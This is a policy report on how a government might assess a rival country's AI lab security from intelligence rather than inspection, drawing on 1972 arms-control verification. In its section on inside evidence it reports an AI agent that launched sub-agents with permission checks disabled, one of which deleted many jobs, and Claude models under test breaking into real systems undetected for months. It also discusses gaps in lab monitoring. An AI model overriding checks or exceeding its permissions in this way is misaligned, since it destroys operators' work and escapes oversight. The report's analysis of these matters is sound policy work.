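# Judging a rival state's AI lab security from national intelligence instead of inspection

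## The question, and the arms-control practice it borrows

A handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the world's most capable AI models. Each government has an interest in the security of the other side's companies as well as its own. A criminal group that stole a powerful model from a laboratory in Hangzhou could use it against American hospitals or power grids, and a theft in San Francisco could hurt China in the same way. Washington and Beijing have a bilateral dialogue on AI risks, but neither lets the other's inspectors into its AI companies.

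A government in that position can still use its intelligence services to gather what evidence they can and estimate how hard it would be to steal from the foreign developer. This report calls that government the assessing state and the developer the assessed lab. The United States and the Soviet Union set a loose precedent in 1972, when they agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals and to check on each other by satellite and radar, because Moscow would not allow foreign inspectors on its territory.

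States are understandably reluctant to admit inspectors. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) describes a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which an inspector who visits a missile base to count warheads may also learn where the base is vulnerable. The paper notes that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what the inspectors learned about his security apparatus to attack him. The tradeoff is particularly bad for an inspection of a lab's security, because it would identify weak points that a thief could use, and the lab may most fear theft by the inspector's own government.

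### What a thief would take

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training until the model performs well. The American research organisation RAND (2024) focused its study of AI theft on the weights because they are the product of all the data, algorithms and enormous amount of computing that went into training. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

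A thief with the weights skips all of that. By RAND's account, he then needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the developer fixes before training. RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is harder to guard than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the weights anyway. With both, he can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and the developer can't recall the stolen file.

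RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. The models were Meta's in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both leaks became known because copies appeared in public. A foreign intelligence service that stole a model would presumably keep the theft secret.

The question arises only when a developer keeps its weights private, because anyone can download open weights without stealing them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, observed in a 2026 report on automated AI research that Chinese developers have historically released their models openly, and that it is uncertain whether they will continue as the models become more dangerous. The leading American companies mostly keep their best weights private. Beijing therefore already has many closed American models to worry about,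 while Washington worries about Chinese models before their release and any that Chinese companies decide never to release.

RAND also supplied the usual vocabulary for how secure a lab is, a scale from SL1 to SL5. Each security level corresponds to the kind of attacker the lab could probably hold off:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional criminals who attack opportunistically and with moderate effort.
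- SL3: organised cybercrime groups, and insiders who abuse their access.
- SL4: the routine operations of the most capable state hacking services.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of those same services.

The scale has been extended since 2024 but has changed little, and RAND's own revision in June 2024 was minor. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, added a parallel scale, which they say builds on the original, for the techniques and know-how behind a model. These can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen. They relabelled the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights. They note that an organisation might reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2, so one grade need not describe a whole lab. Other recent work keeps the original labels. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5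 Standard for AI Security*, set out a standard for the top level, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) contains a design for a facility that would meet it.

Even people inside the industry mostly guess where labs stand on this scale. In *Security*, an undated talk posted by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker stressed that no lab states its level publicly, and estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 or becoming solid at SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. IFP judged in 2026 that well-resourced state-backed thieves could already take model weights, and that no commercial AI data centre was close to SL5.

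If those estimates are roughly right, the assessing state needs little intelligence to conclude that a determined major power could steal from a given foreign lab. It is less clear whether the lab could stop mid-level threats, such as a ransomware gang, a bribed employee, or a smaller state's hacking service, and the answer may well differ between companies.

### What the superpowers could count in 1972

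The arms-control precedent comes from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted each side's defences against incoming missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range ballistic missiles, both silos on land and tubes on submarines. Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each side would instead check the other using "national technical means of verification", a phrase the negotiators left undefined.

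In arms control, national intelligence relied on several kinds of remote sensing. Analysts counted silos, shipyards and defence sites in satellite photographs. Radars tracked missiles in test flights. Listening stations intercepted telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to its engineers during a test. From telemetry, analysts could calculate the missile's throw-weight, the mass it could carry, which limits its warheads. They could also check one source against another, since a trajectory measured by radar should agree with the telemetry. Interpreting the evidence took skill. American analysts, for example, learned to recognise Soviet missiles and bombers on ships by the distinctive crates the Soviets packed them in.

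The best-known limit of satellite photography is that a picture of a missile doesn't show how many warheads are inside, so the Interim Agreement covered launchers, which a satellite could see. In 1960 George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, had already proposed that a ban on nuclear tests cover only explosions large enough for seismic instruments to detect. According to Harack and colleagues, the naval treaties that followed the First World War needed no cooperative checks, because governments thought it infeasible to hide a naval build-up.

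The term "national technical means" was deliberately vague. It let both governments rely on spy satellites, and even promise not to interfere with them, without mentioning them. Specialists knew about the satellites, but neither government acknowledged its own. In a June 1972 memorandum on whether to admit to satellite reconnaissance when the agreements went to Congress, Melvin Laird, the American defence secretary, raised the concern that public recognition would particularly disturb the Soviet Union, which had kept the matter veiled. President Carter publicly acknowledged American photographic satellites only in 1978.

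### Monitoring, verification and espionage

Arms-control specialists usually distinguish monitoring from verification. Monitoring is the collection and processing of evidence, such as an intelligence service's count of the silos under construction at a site. Verification is the judgement, based on that evidence, of whether the other state is keeping its promises. It includes questions that no sensor can settle, such as how to interpret an ambiguous clause and how much doubt to accept. When Secretary of State George Shultz testified in 1988 for the treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles, he conceded that verification is never complete but argued that this treaty's measures were good enough. That was a political judgement with which a reasonable person could have disagreed. Harack and colleagues use "verification" to include monitoring. The narrower usage is more helpful here, because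 an assessment of a lab can fail through bad evidence or through poor judgement of good evidence.

Espionage is secret collection that generally breaks the law of the country it targets, through recruited agents, planted microphones or intrusion into computer networks. The satellites of 1972 were secret too, but they worked from orbit, and the radars and listening posts worked from outside Soviet territory. Writing about AI has blurred the line between espionage and national technical means. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) counts as national technical means any method that a state can use without the other state's approval, including whistleblowers and data on electricity grids "obtained via espionage". The negotiators of 1972 would not have expected the term to cover espionage.

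The blurred line between accepted monitoring and espionage matters more for lab security than for missiles. Much of what protects a set of weights is software configuration, access rules and staff loyalty, and little of this is visible from orbit. An assessing state that wants detailed evidence will be drawn towards espionage, including intrusion into the lab's networks. A court or a foreign ministry is unlikely to accept such an intrusion as the modern equivalent of a satellite photograph.

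The word "verification" also fits badly because the United States and China have no treaty committing them to keep their labs at SL3 or any other level. Without a commitment there is no compliance to check, so the assessing state produces an ordinary intelligence estimate of a foreign weakness. A future agreement could change this, and some proposals for one already allow for national technical means.

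### Who has proposed it for AI

Wasil and colleagues examined ten ways to verify an AI agreement and classed five of them as national technical means. These five are meant to detect secret data centres and training runs that use more computing than an agreement allows. Infrared satellites might spot the heat of a hidden facility. If an intelligence service could measure a site's electricity consumption accurately enough, it could roughly estimate how much computation the site had done. Customs records might show an unexplained surge in imports of AI chips, and financial intelligence might show who paid for them. Insiders could also report violations. The paper pairs each method with a way to defeat it, such as putting the data centre underground or inside a power plant, or buying the chips through shell companies. It assigns checks on "safety and security agreements" to inspectors inside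 the data centre, which is the access that a refusing state withholds.

Harack and colleagues give unilateral methods a supporting role. They say satellites and intelligence operations can show roughly what chips and power plants a rival has, and can make it risky for that state to leave a site off its declaration. They accept that hacking and spying can reveal important secrets, but doubt that these could give reliable, continuing access to the details of every computation in a rival's data centres. They conclude that unilateral verification alone cannot establish compliance with AI regulation. They discuss protecting secrets in one case, where one state gives AI knowledge to another and wants to verify that the recipient safeguards it. That is a condition of a deal between cooperating states, which is different from judging a lab whose government has refused all access.

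The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, also included national technical means in the draft agreement it published in November 2025.

IFP's report is the most concrete about spying. It recommends that American intelligence agencies learn where foreign competitors keep large quantities of chips and how they use them, much as the agencies track nuclear material to support international inspectors. This is partly because the technology for verifying computation cooperatively is immature, and IFP reckons that barely 50 people in the world work on it. If governments want an agreement before the technology is ready, intelligence services will probably have to do much of the checking. The report separately recommends gathering intelligence on Chinese regulators, lab executives, research leads and lab IT systems, so that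 analysts can warn when Chinese AI development poses imminent risks or when companies break their risk-management commitments.

That last recommendation comes nearest to lab security. A service with access to a Chinese lab's IT systems would learn a great deal about how well the lab protects its weights, though IFP doesn't ask for this information. IFP discusses only the theft of American weights, and it wants American agencies to track and mislead foreign spies who target American companies. The advice is sensible from Washington's side, but it means that Beijing would be trying to judge American labs through channels that American counterintelligence is trying to block or feed with false information. China's services can be expected to do the same to American intelligence.

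Existing proposals apply national technical means mainly to chips, data centres and training runs. Neither Wasil and colleagues nor IFP explains how a state could judge from outside whether a foreign lab can protect what it has built. One likely reason is that chips and buildings are much easier to observe than a lab's security, because they take up space, give off heat and, in the case of chips, pass through customs.

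A missile silo is an object in a known place, and if the other side digs an extra one, there is an extra hole in the ground. A lab's security depends on the whole organisation and can fail without any change that an outsider could photograph. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original file where it was. The lab has some chance of noticing, since the files run to terabytes and RAND thinks their bulk makes theft easier to monitor, but an assessing state would have to learn of the theft from the lab, the thief or a copy that surfaced somewhere. Harack and colleagues think it is extremely difficult to show credibly that data has not been copied, but they describe a partial remedy for the general difficulty of proving a negative. Because chips exist in limited numbers, an inspector who can account for most of them knows that any hidden stock must be small. Copies of a file have no such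 limit, so an intelligence service that has traced one stolen copy still does not know how many others there are.

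## What an outside service can observe about a lab's security

An analyst can't collect evidence on a statement as broad as "this lab is secure against a capable state". She has to split it into smaller claims that a document, an informant or an intercepted message could support or contradict. RAND's 2024 study identified 38 distinct ways to attack a lab for its weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study. Nobody outside a lab could check 38 routes one by one, but five claims cover most of the ground:

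- Few people and few machines can reach the weights.
- The lab screens its staff and watches for employees who turn against it.
- Barriers separate the weights from the company's other networks and from the internet.
- The lab would notice an intruder.
- Nobody has taken the weights already.

A thief needs only one way in, so evidence against any of the first four claims counts for more than evidence for it. An analyst who learns that a lab vets its staff carefully still has most of the assessment to do. Learning that the lab's network is wide open may almost settle the assessment, though a good lab has a second defence behind the first. Whether anyone has already taken the weights is a separate question, because a careless lab may never have been robbed and a careful one may have lost its weights before it improved its security.

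The claims concern only model weights, so a lab could satisfy all of them and still have its methods stolen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways to steal know-how, which is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

Evidence can come from the outside of the lab, the thieves, the results of theft, and the inside of the lab. The table shows how the claims relate to these sources.

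| Claim | Outside of the lab | The thieves | Results of theft | Inside of the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few can reach the weights | Published policies, former staff | Which accounts and people they go after | A leaked copy shows that someone had access, seldom who | Access lists and logs |
| Staff screening works | Hiring, court cases | Names of employees they have recruited | Almost nothing | Vetting files, colleagues' behaviour |
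| Barriers protect the weights | Researchers' findings on systems that face the internet | How far they got | Almost nothing | Network plans and settings |
| The lab notices intruders | Incident reports that give the delay | How soon they lost their access | A leak that surprises the lab shows that it missed something | Alarms and incident records |
| Nobody has taken the weights | Company denials | Strong evidence if they hold a copy, weak if they don't | One genuine copy disproves it | Logs, if the lab kept them |
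| Usual age of the evidence | Weeks to years | Live, until the access ends | Unknown, since a copy may surface long after the theft | Live, until the access ends |

### The outside of the lab

Buildings and hiring are the easiest things to see. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation into how American technology companies are responding to foreign spies. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walls off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited from the American intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Staff at a foreign consulate could confirm some of this by watching the buildings from the street and reading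 employees' online profiles.

Such facts bear mainly on staff screening, and they show effort more reliably than results. In August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years, its global head of corporate security. Fourteen months later federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The details come from a Reuters story that The Indian Express published as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. The appointment did not prove that OpenAI was well protected against insiders, although the company did find the device.

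Job advertisements and purchases are less direct evidence. A lab that advertises for an engineer to build a particular safeguard evidently wants that safeguard and may not have it yet. Purchase records would show more, but private companies seldom publish them, so an analyst mostly sees suppliers' announcements.

Some labs describe their own defences. Anthropic included an appendix on weight security in its February *Risk Report* (2026) and published a second, 186-page report in August. According to a security blogger's review, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the second report lists ten controls, including a second person's approval for any access to the weights, limits on how much data can leave the network, and hourly re-authentication for the most privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted its caveats to six of the ten without identifying which six. A foreign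 reader therefore learns how the defences are designed but not the exceptions, which a thief would want to know.

In the August report, Anthropic also said that it built its present protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It put out of scope sophisticated insiders and states that string together previously unknown software flaws, and added that no leading developer is secure against them. A company is unlikely to come closer to announcing that it is below SL4. Companies don't usually invent weaknesses of this kind, though saying that competitors share them makes the admission less damaging.

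Incident reports are the best open evidence on whether a lab notices intruders, because they sometimes give the time an intrusion went unnoticed. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outsider that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them the contractors could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, and reports that nobody took any weights.

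In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office drew a similar conclusion from different incidents, in which Claude models under test had broken into real computer systems. The earliest happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. These incidents are weaker evidence about theft, because the models were getting out of a contractor's misconfigured test environment and Anthropic maintains that its own internal security played no part.

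Published evidence usually carries a date, which helps, but the date can mislead because the evidence may appear months after the changes it describes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a company-wide security drive that began in early April. The company redirected about 150 product engineers, cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Most teams had finished by early summer. A reader in September could infer from the post that the clusters had not all blocked outbound traffic in March, but anyone relying in July on a description from March would have been wrong about the company's security in several ways, with no public document to correct the error.

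### DeepSeek's open database

Private researchers got a rare close look at a Chinese lab after DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 for a model that rivalled OpenAI's best at much lower cost. Wiz, a cloud-security firm, examined DeepSeek's systems from the internet and found about 30 public web addresses, most of them apparently harmless. Within minutes it also found a database that anyone could open without a password and could have taken full control of. The database held more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January, with users' conversations in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal services. Wiz alerted DeepSeek, which promptly secured the database (Fortune, 2025).

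The discovery showed that DeepSeek had left an important internal system open to the internet and had either not noticed or not acted. That counts against DeepSeek on barriers and on noticing trouble. The secret keys in readable logs were also a bad sign for access control, because anyone who read the logs might have used them. The mistake was basic enough that an opportunistic criminal of the kind SL2 is supposed to stop could have found the database.

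The discovery showed much less about the security of DeepSeek's weights. Wiz listed the tables in the database and, for ethical reasons, went no further. It thought an attacker might have been able to take passwords and files from the server, depending on how DeepSeek had configured it, but did not test this. Wiz therefore could not establish whether an attacker could have gone from that server to the machines that held DeepSeek's models. It did not report whether anyone else had accessed the database first. The length of the exposure is also uncertain, because the first log entry shows when the records began, not when the database became reachable. DeepSeek was giving away the weights of its main models, so a thief would have been looking for unreleased models and know-how.

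The evidence covers one server at one company in one month. DeepSeek presumably tightened its security after the publicity, and the episode has no bearing on Alibaba or Moonshot. An analyst in late 2026 could reasonably use it as an example of how a small company behaved when it grew too fast, but not to grade Chinese labs in general, or even DeepSeek's current security.

### What Beijing and Washington can each read

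American labs leave much more public evidence about their security. Their employees talk to reporters, prosecutors file charges in open court, members of Congress publish their letters, and a company that wants to sell shares has to describe its risks. Constantin reports that before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that people were applying for jobs there under false identities and that state-backed actors could pressure staff after they joined.

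Former and current employees have been franker than the companies. Five people told Reuters that some OpenAI staff had complained about security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could read about sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository doesn't contain model weights.

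Private firms have also broken into American labs and announced it. Hacktron AI told Reuters that in July 2026 three of its researchers, with help from an Anthropic model, got into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and from there into internal systems, including the shared repository. In late October a start-up called Cathedral Systems said that it had reached Anthropic Slack channels in which employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described the data as business contact information and basic account records. Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟* reports that the first operation took 72 hours and the second less than 12, but it is an Arabic summary of another outlet's article, so the timings are somewhat uncertain.

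In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews place OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their practices, told the newspaper that the two companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* adds that the rating came from two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify it.

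From these open sources, an analyst in Beijing could conclude with fair confidence that neither company can reliably keep out a top state service. Anthropic admits this, and a well-placed former official agrees. He could also conclude that outsiders can get at some of what staff at both companies write to each other. The security of the weights is harder to judge. Neither company has reported that an outsider reached them in these incidents. A lab near SL3, which should hold off organised criminals, let in a handful of researchers within days. Both findings can be true if the weights are much better protected than the messages and code. The companies say they are, but an outsider has little means of checking.

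The analyst in Beijing also has to consider why each document was written. Lawyers write the risk section of a share prospectus to head off lawsuits, so they list everything that could go wrong. Rosen thinks the labs need more help from the American government, which is a reason to stress their weaknesses. A company that has just had an embarrassing summer will want to stress its repairs.

Chinese developers also publish a great deal, including detailed technical papers on how they trained their models. These papers cover chips and methods but seldom who can log in to which systems. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, publishes lists of the generative AI services it has registered. The security assessment for registration deals largely with what a chatbot might output and what data the developer trained it on.

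China's general cybersecurity rules are more relevant. The multi-level protection scheme requires companies to grade their computer systems on a five-level scale. Under the national standard, a level-three system should withstand organised groups with considerable resources, and a level-four system should withstand hostile states. These levels resemble those on RAND's scale, but each certificate covers a particular system, so one for a company's chatbot would not show how the company protects the cluster where it trains new models.

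English-language reporters cover American labs far more closely than Chinese ones, so a thin file on a Chinese lab mostly reflects that difference in coverage. Washington would need analysts to read company sites, court records and the trade press in Chinese to learn whether a Chinese developer has published anything as frank as Anthropic's August report. Chinese rules in force since 2021 also restrict researchers from publicising unrepaired flaws in software products or sharing them with most foreigners, which probably discourages some reports like Wiz's. Washington therefore has no grounds for treating a lack of reports as evidence that a Chinese lab's security is good or bad.

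### The thieves

An intelligence service can learn about a lab without going near it by watching the people who want to steal from it. The best-known example of this did not involve AI. In January 2018 the newspaper de Volkskrant and the television programme Nieuwsuur reported that the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service, had spent at least a year inside the network of a Russian hacking group called Cozy Bear.

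According to de Volkskrant's *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections*, hackers from the AIVD, a Dutch intelligence service, got into the network of a university building beside Red Square in the summer of 2014. About ten people at a time were working there, and the Dutch could follow what they did on their computers. The Dutch also gained access to a security camera in the corridor, took pictures of everyone who entered, and compared the faces with those of known Russian spies. They concluded that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, led the group.

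That November the Dutch saw the group enter the unclassified part of the US State Department's network using several officials' login details, and warned the American liaison in The Hague. For 24 hours the Dutch told American defenders where to find the servers the Russians were using to control the attack, and the defenders cut them off. In 2015 the Dutch watched the same group break into the Democratic Party's systems and remove thousands of emails and documents. Their access to the group lasted between one and two and a half years. Such groups often change their methods, and a new firewall can be enough to shut out a watcher.

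The story depends on six anonymous American and Dutch sources. The AIVD declined to respond, and AP reported that the Dutch interior minister declined to address it. No government has published the evidence.

If the victim had been an AI lab, a view like this would have shown almost conclusively that a theft had happened, who did it and roughly what they took. The watcher would also have learned about the lab's defences, since thieves who log in with valid credentials have found a weakness in access control. Seeing a failed attempt would be almost as useful, because the watcher would know that the lab had withstood a skilled attacker on a known date.

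The Dutch case is less helpful for judging whether a victim would notice intruders on its own. The State Department's defenders moved quickly because somebody had told them where to look. An assessing state that sees a third party stealing from a foreign lab has the same problem. It can warn the lab and never learn whether the lab would have noticed, or it can keep quiet and risk letting the thief take the weights.

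It also covers only one group of hackers. In 2016 the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, broke into the Democratic Party's computers as well, and American prosecutors later charged its officers with releasing stolen emails. Someone who saw everything in Cozy Bear's room could have missed that operation completely. So if a watched group shows no sign of having stolen from a lab, the assessing state learns something about that group but little about the lab. De Volkskrant calls the Dutch success somewhat of a fluke, and the services that a lab would need SL5 to resist are presumably the hardest to watch.

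Other ways of watching the thieves reveal less. American hackers reportedly got into the phones of several senior Russian intelligence officers in late 2015 and learned that the Russians searched the internet for news of an attack just before launching it. Knowing this would help an analyst attribute an attack and perhaps anticipate one, but it wouldn't show whether the attack worked. In a September 2026 threat report, Anthropic (2026) described hostile operations by users of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, which helps analysts judge how skilled the attackers are. Beijing can read the published report, but the American authorities probably get more, since Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities when it thinks this is appropriate.

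Criminal trials are the slowest source of evidence. In March 2024 American authorities arrested a former Google employee on charges of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI information on China's behalf, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Anything the trial revealed about Google's defences was at least two years old by then.

### The results of theft

Stolen weights may turn up on a file-sharing site, for sale among criminals, or in someone else's product. One genuine copy disproves the claim that nobody has taken the weights, however good the lab's security paperwork is.

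A leaked copy of a model is less informative about the lab's own defences. RAND counted two leaks, from Meta and Mistral, and neither required anyone to break into the developer. Meta had given its model to approved researchers, and somebody posted it online. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. The leaks showed that the companies had poor control over the people they had given copies to, but not how well the companies guarded their own networks.

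An analyst who suspects that somebody is running a stolen copy of a closed model has no original file to compare it with. She can compare only how the two models behave, and a resemblance can have causes other than theft. One is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September 2026 American agencies accused China-based companies of doing this to American models. Distillation doesn't take an enormous operation. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic holds that an attempt can count as successful at roughly 10,000 collected transcripts, provided that they also make the copying model measurably better at risky tasks.

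Borrowed access can also look like a theft of weights. The contractors who used Mythos Preview in April 2026 got answers from the real model, but its weights were not stolen. A criminal who offers access to a famous closed model may only have a key like theirs. A state that mistook either case for a theft of weights would badly misjudge the lab's security.

An analyst who finds no stolen copies of a lab's weights has learned little, since a state that stole them would hide its copy. The absence of past thefts is also a poor guide to future risk. Anthropic argues that stealing weights becomes comparatively more attractive as the company verifies customers more strictly and makes distillation harder.

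Stolen know-how may leave no copy to find. If an employee describes a training technique to a friend at a rival company, the only visible result is that the rival's model improves, and rivals' models improve anyway. According to Lebanon24, the recording device at OpenAI sat behind a television for days before anyone found it. OpenAI has no indication that the engineer improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. But if the device recorded a discussion of training methods, a search for copied files would not reveal that.

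### The inside of the lab

With an informant on the staff or access to the network, a service can look at the defences directly and learn how many people have access, which alarms went off last week, and what exceptions the lab has made to its own rules. For example, the speaker in *Security* mentioned that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops. Colleagues would know this, but a published policy is unlikely to include it. Only inside access gives strong evidence on all five claims. It is also the kind of collection most likely to cause a diplomatic crisis, particularly if the service breaks in.

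Even a spy inside a lab would find gaps in the evidence, because labs don't know everything about themselves. Anthropic monitors its staff's use of its models partly by sampling. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led the company to raise its risk rating all happened in a category of traffic of which it checked 0.2%. In another case, an employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to check, so reading every log in the company wouldn't have shown a spy what the agent intended.

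Informants have a partial view too. The staff who complained about OpenAI thought foreign governments could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about its technology, while the company insists that it invests heavily in security, and both could be sincere. An engineer who can open hundreds of files he doesn't need will reasonably think security is poor, but he may not know how the company guards the weights or whether the security team can see him opening the files.

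Evidence from inside a lab also goes out of date when the lab fixes its weaknesses. A staff member of METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring system with the company's permission, and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has since fixed some of them. A foreign service that had obtained a list of the weaknesses in March would not know which ones remained unless it tried them, which would mean attacking the lab.

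## Whether a treaty could protect this kind of collection

A government can usually make foreign surveillance harder by jamming listening stations, encrypting signals or putting a roof over whatever satellites have been photographing. A state that assesses a rival from a distance would want the rival to promise not to do these things. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged such promises in 1972, and one group of AI researchers has since copied them into a draft treaty.

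### The promises of 1972

In Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), the ABM Treaty, each government promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification, and not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification by those means. The Interim Agreement on missile launchers, whose text the National Academies reprinted, contains the same promises.

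Interference means acting on the sensor, such as dazzling a satellite with a laser, while concealment means hiding something at home, such as covering a missile silo. The negotiators restricted the ban on concealment to deliberate measures that got in the way of checking the treaty's own limits. Neither side had to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a shipyard that already built submarines indoors could continue doing so. The treaty also created a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could raise suspicions, discuss unintended interference and volunteer information.

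The bargain suited both governments because each had its own satellites and could accept what the other learned from its satellites. It is much less clear that a government could accept a rival learning how its AI labs protect their models.

### Encrypted telemetry

The ban on concealment led to a dispute over telemetry from missile tests. Soviet engineers encrypted some of theirs, and the Americans complained in the consultative commission. According to *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, a press article of the period, the Soviets encrypted telemetry again in December 1978, in a test of the SS-18, their heaviest missile. Cyrus Vance, the American secretary of state, was then negotiating the next treaty, SALT II.

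Vance wanted a rule against withholding telemetry when this would impede verification. After meeting Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko on 22 December, Vance (1978) reported in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* that Gromyko had still not withdrawn the Soviet claim that telemetry was irrelevant to verification. The next day Gromyko accepted a modified wording and said he would recommend it to the Politburo. Vance told him that a Soviet practice of 29 July would impede verification even under the Soviet version of the rule. Gromyko "did not contradict" this, Vance (1978) wrote in *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*.

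SALT II, signed in June 1979, left each side free to encrypt its telemetry except where encryption impeded verification of the treaty. An American participant in the talks, interviewed for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, called the concession a "Catch 22". The Americans couldn't tell whether an encrypted channel carried anything relevant to the treaty without reading it, and they couldn't rely on the word of the Soviets, who knew but were under suspicion.

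The United States never ratified SALT II. President Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* notes that both governments still had a legal duty not to defeat the treaty. President Reagan abandoned it in 1986. Encrypted telemetry was among the violations he cited, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

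### The same promises applied to a lab

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft an agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Article X repeats, almost word for word, the ABM Treaty's promises not to interfere with the other side's national technical means of verification and not to impede them through deliberate concealment. They acknowledge the borrowing and explain national technical means as satellite imagery, signals collection and other remote sensing. They left out the ABM Treaty's sentence exempting current construction practices from the concealment ban.

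Their agreement would ban training AI models above a set amount of computing, and the promises make reasonable sense for that purpose. A government has few honest reasons to disguise a data centre as a warehouse, and doing so would hide the computing that the agreement limits.

Lab security is a harder case. Suppose a treaty contained the same two promises and also required each side's leading labs to protect their weights at SL3. A lab at that level would encrypt its traffic, divide its work into compartments, vet its staff and cut its most sensitive networks off from the internet. Each of these measures would also keep a foreign intelligence service from finding out whether the lab met the standard. A lab that dropped them to be transparent would violate the treaty's SL3 requirement. Missile engineers never had this problem, since a missile flies just as well with unencrypted telemetry.

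A lawyer for the lab could reply that its secrecy isn't *deliberate* concealment in the treaty's sense. Under SALT II, the term meant measures a state took deliberately to hinder verification, whereas a lab encrypts its files to stop thieves. This reply works fairly well if the thieves are criminals, but badly if they are foreign intelligence services, because the service that wants to verify may be the same one that wants to steal, and the lab is then hiding its files from the verifier on purpose.

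Restoring the ABM Treaty's exemption for current practices wouldn't help much either. Labs' current practices are widely thought to be inadequate, and the better labs are changing theirs quickly. Anthropic, for example, overhauled its defences between April and the summer of 2026, so an exemption fixed that March would have covered only its old arrangements, leaving the new ones open to complaint.

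Scher and colleagues account for secrecy elsewhere in the draft. Article VII allows inspectors less physical access to sensitive data centres, such as those of militaries and intelligence agencies, in return for more automated checks. But that rule applies to inspections and doesn't weaken the promise in Article X.

### Possible repairs

Negotiators could agree on a list of what labs may keep secret. Each side would let the other's labs encrypt weights, restrict access to them and hide the details of their alarms, and both would agree not to hide other things. SALT II could be a model, because it allowed encryption in general but banned shelters over silos that impeded verification. For labs, however, the list would have to include nearly everything that bears on security, leaving the treaty to protect a rival's view of buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, which a satellite could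 probably see anyway. A state could also cheat on other parts of the treaty inside a network that the list allowed it to seal.

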